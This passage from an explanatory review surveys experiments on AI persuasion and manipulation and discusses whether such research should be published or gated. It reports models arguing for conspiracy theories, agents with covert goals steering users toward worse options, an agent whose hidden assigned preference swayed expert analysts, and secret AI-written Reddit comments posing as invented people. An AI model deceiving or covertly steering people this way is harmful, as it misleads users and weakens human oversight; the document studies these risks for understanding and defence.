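Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training (here, extra training to make an existing model better at persuading) mattered more. Instructing a model to pack its answers with facts also made it much more persuasive. Tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics added little, which fits the mixed results of other experiments on personalised messages.

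In a Nature study the same year, models supported one of the leading candidates in conversations with people during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Simon reports that the conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video adverts do, and that the models again seemed to persuade people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

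Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either a person or an AI, and the researchers did not tell participants which. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

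The researchers sought out strong human persuaders. They held a tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to join the study. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The study also included 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

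| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only about 1 point more persuasive, a gain that could easily be due to chance. (The 4.1-point lead comes from a comparison within one study. Calculated the same way, AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.) None of the 275 people in these two studies had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

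In the last study, participants talked about the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for it. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's threefold advantage may not carry over to ordinary fundraising. Giving away a £1 bonus is easier than committing to a monthly payment, and canvassers may do better in person than by typing to strangers.

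### Why the AI won

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limited version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI.

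Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims a group made accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between groups. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between people and AI. Because the 89% applies to group averages, the number of claims would predict the result of a single conversation much less accurately. The restrictions also changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it's unclear whether the number of claims alone made the difference.

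The researchers plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling adds about the same amount. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one, which implies:

gain per doubling = 4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points

On this estimate, a model that made 74 claims would gain only another 2.6 points, and only if people could absorb that many claims. The average conversation already included around 1,900 words from the AI.

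"Checkable" claims can be false, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive, though the data can't separate them. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If so, persuading them with many true statements could still come close to manipulation, because it would exploit a shortcut in their reasoning.

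### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model is free to lie. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) |
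|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

There was no control group, but earlier trials of this kind found almost no change in people who had talked about something else.

GPT-4o's standard safeguards made little difference to how well it promoted conspiracy theories, but instructing it to be accurate cut this ability by about two-thirds, partly because it then failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, which lowered belief by 14 points. The other three recent models mostly complied.

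Accuracy did not remove the effect completely, because a model can mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. In the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations promoting a theory, belief still rose by 11.5 points. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately could miss this selective use of facts.

Truth had one advantage in the first experiment, which was that large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against a theory. Of these people, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But people rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial, so a misleading chatbot would not necessarily put users off.

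### Advice with a hidden purpose

A model can also manipulate someone by posing as a neutral adviser. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to resolve a conflict, with one of three AI agents. The first tried to benefit the user. The second covertly steered people towards an option that was not the best for them. The third had the same aim but could also use a set of established psychological tactics.

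The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of rating the hidden option above the best one. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The table shows what the ratios would mean if 20% of people who talked to the neutral agent preferred the hidden option. The 20% figure is invented for illustration.

| Decision and agent | Odds ratio | Share preferring the hidden option |
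|---|---|---|
| Financial, covert aim | 5.24 | 57% |
| Financial, covert aim and tactics | 7.96 | 67% |
| Emotional, covert aim | 5.52 | 58% |
| Emotional, covert aim and tactics | 5.71 | 59% |

These effects are large, but the decisions were hypothetical, so people may have deferred to the agent more readily than they would with their own savings at stake.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version that had the same goal but was told not to deceive them. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

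The effects depended heavily on the topic. On investments, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and more people staked bonus money on the strategy they had chosen. On public policy, people who talked to either version were more likely to agree to sign a petition, but neither version had a detectable effect on donations. The model did worst on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

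The cards also argued for one side, so the comparison shows only how much a conversation adds to the effect of biased written material. The total effect of biased advice could be larger. Results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a trial in one country may not reliably predict results in another.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

Expertise may offer less protection than expected. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the analysis of what causes what, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists worked with Anthropic's agent Claude Code and had to recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

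*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a trial in which analysts faced four choices about method, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip decided which option the AI agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

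Participants chose the option the agent preferred 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The agent's influence on the method seems to have affected the conclusion. The agent's assigned preference about the final recommendation had no statistically significant effect, but in an exploratory analysis, its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

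One reason for caution is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out. Another is that both options were reasonable, so the analysts gave up little by agreeing, and the trial doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad one. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the result as a problem for human oversight of AI-assisted work.

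The trial also shows that persuasion is hard to separate from manipulation. The analysts could inspect and reject every reason the agent gave, but they could not know that it would have argued just as well for the other option if the coin had landed the other way.

### Attachment and hidden facts

Influence may also build up over weeks as someone becomes fond of a chatbot. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Gausen (2025) described studies that followed people over time. Participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, a pattern Gausen compared to addiction. They grew most attached to models that showed moderate interest in forming a relationship.

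Other psychologists doubt that words such as "attachment" and "addiction" fit. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The disagreement matters for treatment but less for judging the commercial risk, because a company that earns more when people stay longer benefits from the habit whether or not it meets a clinical definition.

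AISI also studies whether models can infer hidden facts. This ability could help a manipulator learn what a person has chosen not to reveal, but as with digital twins, that would not necessarily make the person easier to influence.

### Does psychology make the models more persuasive?

If AI persuades people mainly through the amount of information it presents, research on the mind may so far have added little to its persuasiveness. Two of the trials tested this directly by giving some models psychological tactics to use.

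The experiment with 233 people found no clear evidence that the tactics made the covert agent more effective overall. But each group had only about 78 people. By the sample-size formula used earlier for adverts, a comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of about 23 percentage points or more, so the tactics could have helped a good deal without the trial detecting it.

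Akbulut and colleagues' test is stronger because it was much larger. In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions asked for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. But on most measures, the model was about equally effective with and without those instructions. They made it more effective on two, strengthening beliefs about investments and reversing preferences about supplements.

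Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more change in beliefs. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences, since the model may, for instance, have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting.

The human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study provide some indirect evidence. They said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, perhaps to suit the person they were talking to, so this was not a randomised test.

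The donation study is a partial exception, because behavioural research helped the researchers choose which facts to use. They told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, since an earlier study had found that this was effective in getting people to act. It also found that conversations packed with information were less effective at prompting political action. Behavioural research may matter more for changing what people do than for changing what they think.

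These results don't show that psychology is useless to a manipulator. The models used broad, well-known tactics, and a system trained on the results of millions of conversations might discover more effective ones. The participants had also already agreed to talk. Psychological knowledge may help more with getting people to start a conversation or with keeping them in it, as companion apps try to do when users say goodbye. The experiments on dark patterns showed that it also helps with designing web pages that manipulate users.

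### From a paid conversation to a whole audience

Participants in these trials receive money to pay attention. Outside a trial, most people who see an invitation to chat will ignore it, so the average effect on an audience is:

effect across the audience = share who engage × effect on those who engage

If a conversation moves people by 10 points and 2% of the audience takes part, the average shift across the whole audience is 0.2 points. In the beauty campaign described earlier, about 0.3% of the women reached clicked on an advert. At that rate, the average shift would be 0.03 points.

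A written message can therefore have a larger total effect than a more persuasive chatbot conversation. If a conversation is 41 to 52% more effective per person, it matches the message's total effect only when at least 66 to 71 people have the conversation for every 100 who read the message. Few campaigns could expect that, because reading a paragraph takes much less effort than a 14-minute discussion.

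Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. But the difficulty of getting attention mainly protects people against persuaders who don't already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that run them don't need to find one.

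The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants to a follow-up survey, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. If 2% of an audience had talked with the AI, the remaining shift averaged across the whole audience would be about 0.04 points. In the donation study, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

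How much this matters depends on when people act. A campaign that talks to voters a year before an election would lose most of its effect, but a fraudster only needs the victim to stay convinced until they send the money.

Real audiences also hear from other people, who may correct what a model told them. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people who had heard a model's case for a conspiracy theory then talked to a model that corrected the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before they heard that case. This is encouraging, but participants were corrected immediately and told that the first model had misled them, which rarely happens in real deceptions.

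False beliefs may also spread less easily. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Across all models, hearing the case against the theory cut the share willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points, which was not quite statistically significant. The posts were only for the experiment, so people might behave differently on a real platform.

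Hackenburg and colleagues note that when rival campaigns use equally good models, power could shift to the companies that supply them, since those companies decide which positions the models will argue for. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories shows that a supplier can have this kind of influence, in this case for a good purpose.

Cost estimates suggest that LLMs offer campaigns a useful but modest saving. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, cited by Simon, estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 with traditional campaign methods. For $1 million, a campaign could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI does little to reduce.

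### Why large effects outside experiments are hard to find

People are already using AI to influence others. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of influence operations using it to write quickly in many languages. State-linked groups have also used it to create false identities and get jobs at Western companies. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns use AI to hold text conversations with voters. This is evidence of what Goldstein and Sastry call observed use, but it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Good evidence of large effects outside experiments is scarce.

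One explanation is that the effects really are small. People have little attention to spare, many already hold firm views, and most of the effect of a single conversation fades. Simon favours this view and expects these constraints to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. The history of advertising supports it, since people greatly exaggerated the power of earlier techniques. If this view is right, making models even more persuasive would change little, because the same constraints would remain.

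The other explanation is that nobody can see the effects. If AI conversations moved 0.2% of voters to a different candidate, an experiment would need about a million people in each group to detect it reliably, by the same sample-size formula. An organisation running a covert campaign has no reason to publish its results, and victims might not report the campaign because they may not realise they were influenced. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial never mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

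The trials tested short conversations with strangers, so they may also have missed the most important case, which is AI that people talk to every day. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a post on an AI-risk forum, accepts that brief contact with an untrusted source is unlikely to change important behaviour, but argues that friends and partners probably have far more influence than existing methods of mass persuasion because they spend so much time with a person. If so, AI that people talked to every day could have a very large effect without being unusually good at arguing.

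The available evidence fits the first explanation better for a single conversation, because several trials have measured the effect of one conversation and some have followed up with participants to see how much of it lasts. There is much less evidence about years of daily use. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

A chatbot company could find out by giving randomly chosen users a model with a slight bias and following them for a year. Doing that without telling them would be manipulation, and telling them might change the result. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who agree to use a model that may be biased, without being told whether theirs is biased or in which direction. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and many volunteers would probably drop out.

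## Whether withholding or delaying publication would help

Researchers who find a better way to influence people can choose how much of it to make public. Suppose a team discovers that a sequence of messages makes lonely people spend more on a companion app. The team could publish everything, including the messages and the code that produced them, or report the effect without the messages. It could wait a year to give regulators time to respond, or ask security specialists to review the paper first. If it had foreseen the result, it could have decided not to run the study.

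AI developers have already tried some of these options. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early LLM, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students then built and published their own version to show that holding back GPT-2 was futile. Another team built a model called Grover specifically to write fake news, so that others could study the threat. The team at first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email, but released it to everyone several months later.

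### Dual-use review in the life sciences

Most experience with withholding research comes from biology. When two teams made the H5N1 flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, an American advisory board on biosecurity read both papers. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, reports that all 23 members recommended removing key details and sharing them only with researchers who needed them. The journals agreed, but no good international system existed for passing on the details, and no agency would take on the job. Within months the board recommended full publication, partly for this reason and partly because it had decided the work was less dangerous than it first seemed.

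A 2012 American policy tried to identify risky work earlier, because a finished manuscript is almost impossible to contain. It required funding agencies to look for projects that involved any of 15 pathogens and toxins and could produce one of seven effects, such as making a germ more transmissible. Researchers whose projects met these conditions had to write a plan to reduce the risk. If the plan was not good enough, the agency could classify the research, withdraw its funding, or ask the researchers to leave details out of their papers.

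Few projects would need much attention under such a system. Holtcamp cites a review of 734 research registrations at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A first screening flagged 1.6% as possibly dangerous, and a closer look found none whose results people could readily use to harm the public. A similar screening in psychology would probably flag far more, since almost any finding about persuasion has a harmful use.

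Journals have done less than funders. In a survey from the same period, 155 of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals responded, and only 7.7% of those had a written dual-use policy. One editor had reviewed dual-use papers without having heard the term. Having a policy also rarely changed what a journal published. Editors of 23 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, proposed an extra security review in 2003, and many other journals later adopted one, but *Between Scylla and Charybdis* (Bezuidenhout and Morrison, 2016) reports that no journal had yet rejected a paper on security grounds. In 2005 one journal published a paper showing how 4 grams of botulinum toxin at a single dairy plant could kill 400,000 people, although the US health department had asked it not to.

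The survey is well over a decade old, and some large publishers now ask more of authors. Nature's journals, for example, use a reporting form with a section on dual use. The section covers threats to public health, national security, farming and ecosystems, with a catch-all for other areas, but the specific experiments it lists concern vaccines, toxins and pathogens, so a researcher submitting a paper on manipulation would have little to declare.

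The current American policy, which the White House released in July 2026, has a similar focus. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), it replaces a limited list of pathogens with a judgement about the research's possible consequences. It stops federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarises the seven outcomes that count, which include undermining vaccines and recreating an extinct agent, and a study of persuasion would produce none of them.

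The policy's other requirements are less clear. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes new review and reporting rules for all life sciences research. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* defines the term to cover the study of living organisms and every discipline of biology, which could include neuroscience and perhaps some psychology. The White House will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology, including simulated experiments, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). That group might be interested in a model of brain activity, but probably not in a model of how voters respond to messages. The Human Brain Project's opinion on dual use fits this subject better than any of these rules because it explicitly covered political uses,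 but that programme has ended.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Whether publishing a finding increases misuse depends on what attackers and defenders could do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and could use it, and whether defenders would learn something new, have a good defence available and find it easy to spread. They reject the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, because every team could say that. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

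An organisation that can easily use a paper could often have made the discovery itself, so publication may matter less to it than to a weaker one. For a given attacker:

probability of gaining from publication = P(can use it) × P(would not have found it otherwise)

With invented numbers:

| Attacker | Can use the paper | Would not have found it otherwise | Gains from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
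| Large platform | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Medium-sized marketing firm | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Lone fraudster | 10% | 98% | 10% |

Shevlane and Dafoe call the middle of this range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends partly on what the researchers release. A new idea mostly helps skilled attackers, while code or a trained model also helps people who could not have built it. AI agents probably widen the zone too. If an agent could turn the paper into a working program for the fraudster, the 10% in the first column might become 50%, which would raise the probability of gaining to 49%.

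Delay only helps until attackers find the result themselves. If they would do so at random, at an average rate of *λ* times a year, a delay of *T* years keeps the result from them for an average of:

(1 − e^(−*λT*)) / *λ* years

If others would take two years on average to rediscover a finding, delaying its publication by one year gains about nine months. If AI cuts that average to three months, the same delay gains only about three months. In both cases, the extra time is worth little unless defenders can use it.

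A company can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the update to every user automatically. Human weaknesses are harder to fix because the habits behind them are often useful. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud exploited the habit of recognising others by voice, which people would not want to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant share of cases. Their conclusion covers only misuse, so research that would increase it may still be worth publishing for its benefits to patients or to science.

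### A bias, a list of tactics and a trained model

A newly discovered bias is probably safe to publish in most cases. Large platforms may already have found it through A/B tests, though a small shop could learn something from the paper. Regulators and consumer groups run no such tests, so they would gain more from it than the platforms would.

A ranked list of persuasive tactics is close to a set of instructions. Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments produced such a list for dark patterns. A small company could use it to avoid the cost of testing, but a regulator could also use it to decide which designs to investigate first, then order companies to change them. One change to a website protects all its users, and this is the kind of central fix that makes publication safer in Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis.

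No one can fix arguments and emotional appeals in the same way. But trials in which models were told to use well-known tactics found little overall benefit, so a list of such tactics would not help a manipulator much. Publishing a ranking of ready-made messages is riskier. There was good reason to report how well GPT-4 could identify the most damaging anti-vaccination posts, but readers don't need the top-ranked posts to understand the result, so leaving them out loses little of scientific value.

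The argument for withholding is strongest for a trained model of human choice, because people who could never have built Chiron can download and run it. Defenders benefit mainly from knowing that such a model exists and how accurate it is, which they can learn from the paper. Independent researchers, however, may need the model itself to check the figures. For now, withholding Chiron would probably achieve little, because an ordinary LLM did about as well on the questionnaire that was entirely new to Chiron. That would change if specialised models became much better than general ones.

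### Can people be warned?

Telling people about a bias does not necessarily protect them from it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), the economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about end-of-life care, with one option already selected. They told some participants about this default beforehand. They told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced people's choices.

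Psychological inoculation warns people about a manipulative technique, shows them a weakened example and explains how it works, so that they can recognise it later. In a large study published in *Science Advances* in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and his colleagues made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dilemmas, and ran some of them as adverts on YouTube. More than 22,000 users answered a test question within about a day, and those who had seen a video identified the technique correctly roughly 5 percentage points more often than those who had not.

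That is a useful gain for a cheap advert, but recognising a technique in a quiz is easier than resisting it when it appears in a message from a friend. Follow-up studies also suggest the benefit fades over weeks or months without reminders. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games and found that players had mostly become more likely to call any news false, including true news. If inoculation works partly by making people suspicious of everything, it could also weaken trust in good information.

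Specific corrections can have larger effects. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, people abandoned the false belief after learning that a model had misled them and exactly how it had done so. But only someone who knows what the victim was told can make such a correction. Defenders can therefore use published research on manipulation, though the most dependable fixes change the website or the rules rather than the person.

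### The Facebook and Reddit experiments

In June 2014 Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors published an experiment on 689,003 users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some positive posts from one group's news feeds and some negative posts from another's. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own. The largest effects had a Cohen's *d* of 0.02, which means that a randomly chosen treated person would differ from a randomly chosen untreated person in the expected direction about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

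The study found only a tiny effect, but it caused a major scandal because users had consented only by agreeing to Facebook's general terms. The journal, PNAS, added a statement of concern about consent but did not retract the paper. That October, Facebook announced extra internal review for sensitive research and more training for its researchers, but it kept experimenting on its users, including in ordinary product tests.

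A group of ethicists led by Michelle Meyer had warned in *Nature* that the outrage would lead companies to keep such research secret to avoid criticism. Outsiders cannot count unpublished experiments, so it is hard to say how far this happened. Publication did not stop altogether. Facebook's parent company later worked with academics on the experiments around the 2020 American election, whose participants consented.

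The second scandal involved r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and reward replies that change their mind. Over several months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. Some comments came from invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Others were tailored to personal details an LLM had inferred from a user's earlier posts. According to the team's draft, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as ordinary ones.

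The researchers told the forum's moderators after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter ethics review. The team then decided not to publish.

This response will probably discourage other academics from running similar experiments, but it would not discourage a company or government that planned to keep its campaign secret. Not publishing the paper did not help the users who had already been deceived, and it kept other researchers from properly checking a striking claim. In both scandals, people objected mainly to how the researchers had treated participants, which is a reason to require consent. Withholding the findings would not have addressed that objection.

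### What scientists are responsible for

Douglas considers four arguments for letting scientists ignore how others might use their work. One is that knowledge is valuable in itself. He accepts that it may be, but says that if this value outweighed everything else, societies would have to put science ahead of healthcare. Another is that nobody can predict how people will use a discovery. He replies that the outcome of selling arms to rebels in a civil war is also very uncertain, but few people would let a government ignore it when deciding whether to allow the sales.

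The third argument is that someone else will make the discovery anyway. Douglas points to the H5N1 researchers, who agreed to pause their work for 60 days but paused for about a year. Delays like that could give governments time to prepare. This reply is weaker for psychology, because platforms could keep running their own experiments while the academics waited.

Douglas finds the fourth argument the most promising. Scientists could concentrate on science and leave misuse to specialists, much as defence lawyers represent their clients and leave justice to the legal system. But this works only if someone else does deal with misuse. Ethics committees mostly consider how a study treats its participants, and under American federal rules they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a risk of the research. Douglas therefore concludes that scientists can usually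 ignore misuse, but should make at least a quick assessment when there is a clear and severe risk. He suggests that a specialist agency could advise them, which would help psychologists who don't know how an advertiser might use their results.

Scientists also have a duty to share their work, and Bezuidenhout and Morrison show how this can conflict with the duty to guard against misuse. The Wellcome Trust, a large medical research funder, asked applicants both to confirm that they had considered harmful uses and to make their data available with as few restrictions as possible. Open data let other researchers check results and reuse them. Without public evidence, nobody could have shown that nudges work far less well than journals had suggested, or judged the claims of companies that sell psychological targeting. If academics kept their findings on manipulation secret, companies would still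 have their own, and the public would know even less about what those companies can do. This is a strong argument for publishing findings, but a weaker one for publishing ready-to-use tools.

### Warnings attached to open releases

Researchers often warn about manipulation and release the tools anyway, as Ye and colleagues did with Chiron. They also wrote that people must not use it for unauthorised profiling, covert surveillance or automated decisions about hiring, credit or insurance, but the first page of their paper links to the model, code and data.

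Wang and colleagues give an even more detailed warning about HumanLLM, their model trained to act out psychological tendencies. They say it could exploit people's weaknesses or write persuasive stories for fraud and similar schemes, and they advise against using it for political messaging or automated negotiation. They released all the data, code and weights so that others could reproduce and examine the work. Hello Group, a Chinese company that runs social and dating apps, supported the project and employs several of its authors. So even if the model had been withheld from the public, at least one company with a commercial interest in influencing people would have had access to the work.

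Cheng and colleagues, who trained persuaders on simulated listeners, mention the risk of harmful or covert persuasion in their introduction. They also say the research could make AI safer, because developers test their models on simulated people and need them to behave realistically. The same simulated listeners could help a developer find a manipulative model before release, but they could also help someone train a model to manipulate people.

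Warnings like these can help careful users, such as a clinic or a university deciding whether to adopt a model. They do little to stop people who want to manipulate others, because nobody has to follow a paper's advice. Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds on their model add safety training and monitor its use, but a fraudster has no reason to do either.

Neither the Chiron nor the HumanLLM ethics statement discusses a middle course, such as publishing the paper and test results first and withholding the weights until outsiders have measured how much the model helps a manipulator. This would delay honest researchers somewhat, but the team could still release everything later. Once people have downloaded the weights, the team can't retrieve those copies.

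## Controlling access to models, data and training material

A developer can publish a model and still try to limit who uses it and for what. The developer can attach a licence, approve users one by one, leave some material out of the training data, or restrict what the finished model will do. Governments could require any of these measures.

### A licence for non-commercial use

Meta released TRIBE v2, its model of how the brain responds to films, sound and text, on 26 March 2026. The weights and code came with a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC) that forbids uses "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Meta, as the owner, would have to enforce it. An advertising agency with careful lawyers would probably avoid the model, and deterring cautious companies like this is the main thing such a licence can achieve.

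Four days after the release, a specialist in search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank well in search results) put a free tool called NeuralSEO online. In *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model Into a Free SEO Tool*, Yesilyurt (2026) explains that the tool uses an LLM to write 10 to 20 possible titles for a web page and a speech program to read them aloud. TRIBE v2 then predicts the brain's response to each title, and the tool ranks the titles by predicted clicks.

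Two tools for scoring adverts followed. *Ad Brain Scorer*, online by 12 April, compares adverts on seven scores, labelled with names such as "Memory Encoding" and "Reward & Motivation". By 7 May, a page called *TRIBE v2: Creative Neural Scoring* had given an advert for a $2 million holiday home 27.1 points out of 100, at a cost of about six cents. Scoring a hundred adverts at that price would cost about $6, less than paying three people to watch one advert at the $2.50 each that Hewitt and colleagues assume.

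These tools show how quickly marketers can adapt a research model, but they don't prove that anyone broke the licence. Yesilyurt labels NeuralSEO as non-commercial. A shop owner who used it to choose a title would be using it commercially, but Meta couldn't detect that use from the title. The holiday-home score looks closest to commercial use, although the page doesn't show whether anyone paid for it or acted on it.

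No one has shown that the scores predict sales, either. None of the three pages presents sales data, and The Keyword, a marketing publication, wrote a week after the model's release that any link to advertising results was unconfirmed. The scores also rely on reverse inference, which often fails. The holiday-home page lists the amygdala among the regions behind its emotion score, but the predictions it describes are for 20,484 points on the cortex, which does not include the amygdala. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, this is observed use without evidence of performance. Marketers who trust the scores are the people most likely to lose money.

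A ban on commercial use is also poorly suited to preventing manipulation. It excludes a company that wants to develop a treatment for depression, but arguably not a political group that wants to frighten voters. A licence could ban manipulation itself, as the makers of Chiron tried to ban covert surveillance, but that ban would be just as hard to enforce.

### Choosing who gets the weights

Gated access means restricting a model or dataset to approved people or purposes. TRIBE v2 is already lightly gated. Its users must request access to Llama 3.2-3B, the LLM that processes its text, according to the documentation for Brain Encoding Response Generator. But people who use a website such as NeuralSEO don't have to request access, because the person who built the site already has it.

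Meta has tried a stricter gate before. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them online. If each of *n* approved users has a probability *q* of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With 200 users and a probability of only 0.5% each, that is 63%. A single leak is enough to defeat the gate.

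Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights and run the model for approved users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that such a developer can monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options.

Hosting a model like TRIBE v2, instead of releasing its parameters, could make some harmful uses harder while barely affecting ordinary research. The search for an image that activates a brain region uses the model's parameters at every step. A host could return only the predictions and limit the number of requests, which would make this search much slower but still let a neuroscientist test a few hundred pictures. These restrictions would hinder researchers who need to look inside the model, for example to find out why it makes a particular error.

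### What health data schemes can teach

Health researchers have used gated access for years, in ways that would also suit models of behaviour:

| Scheme | How it works | Equivalent for a model of people |
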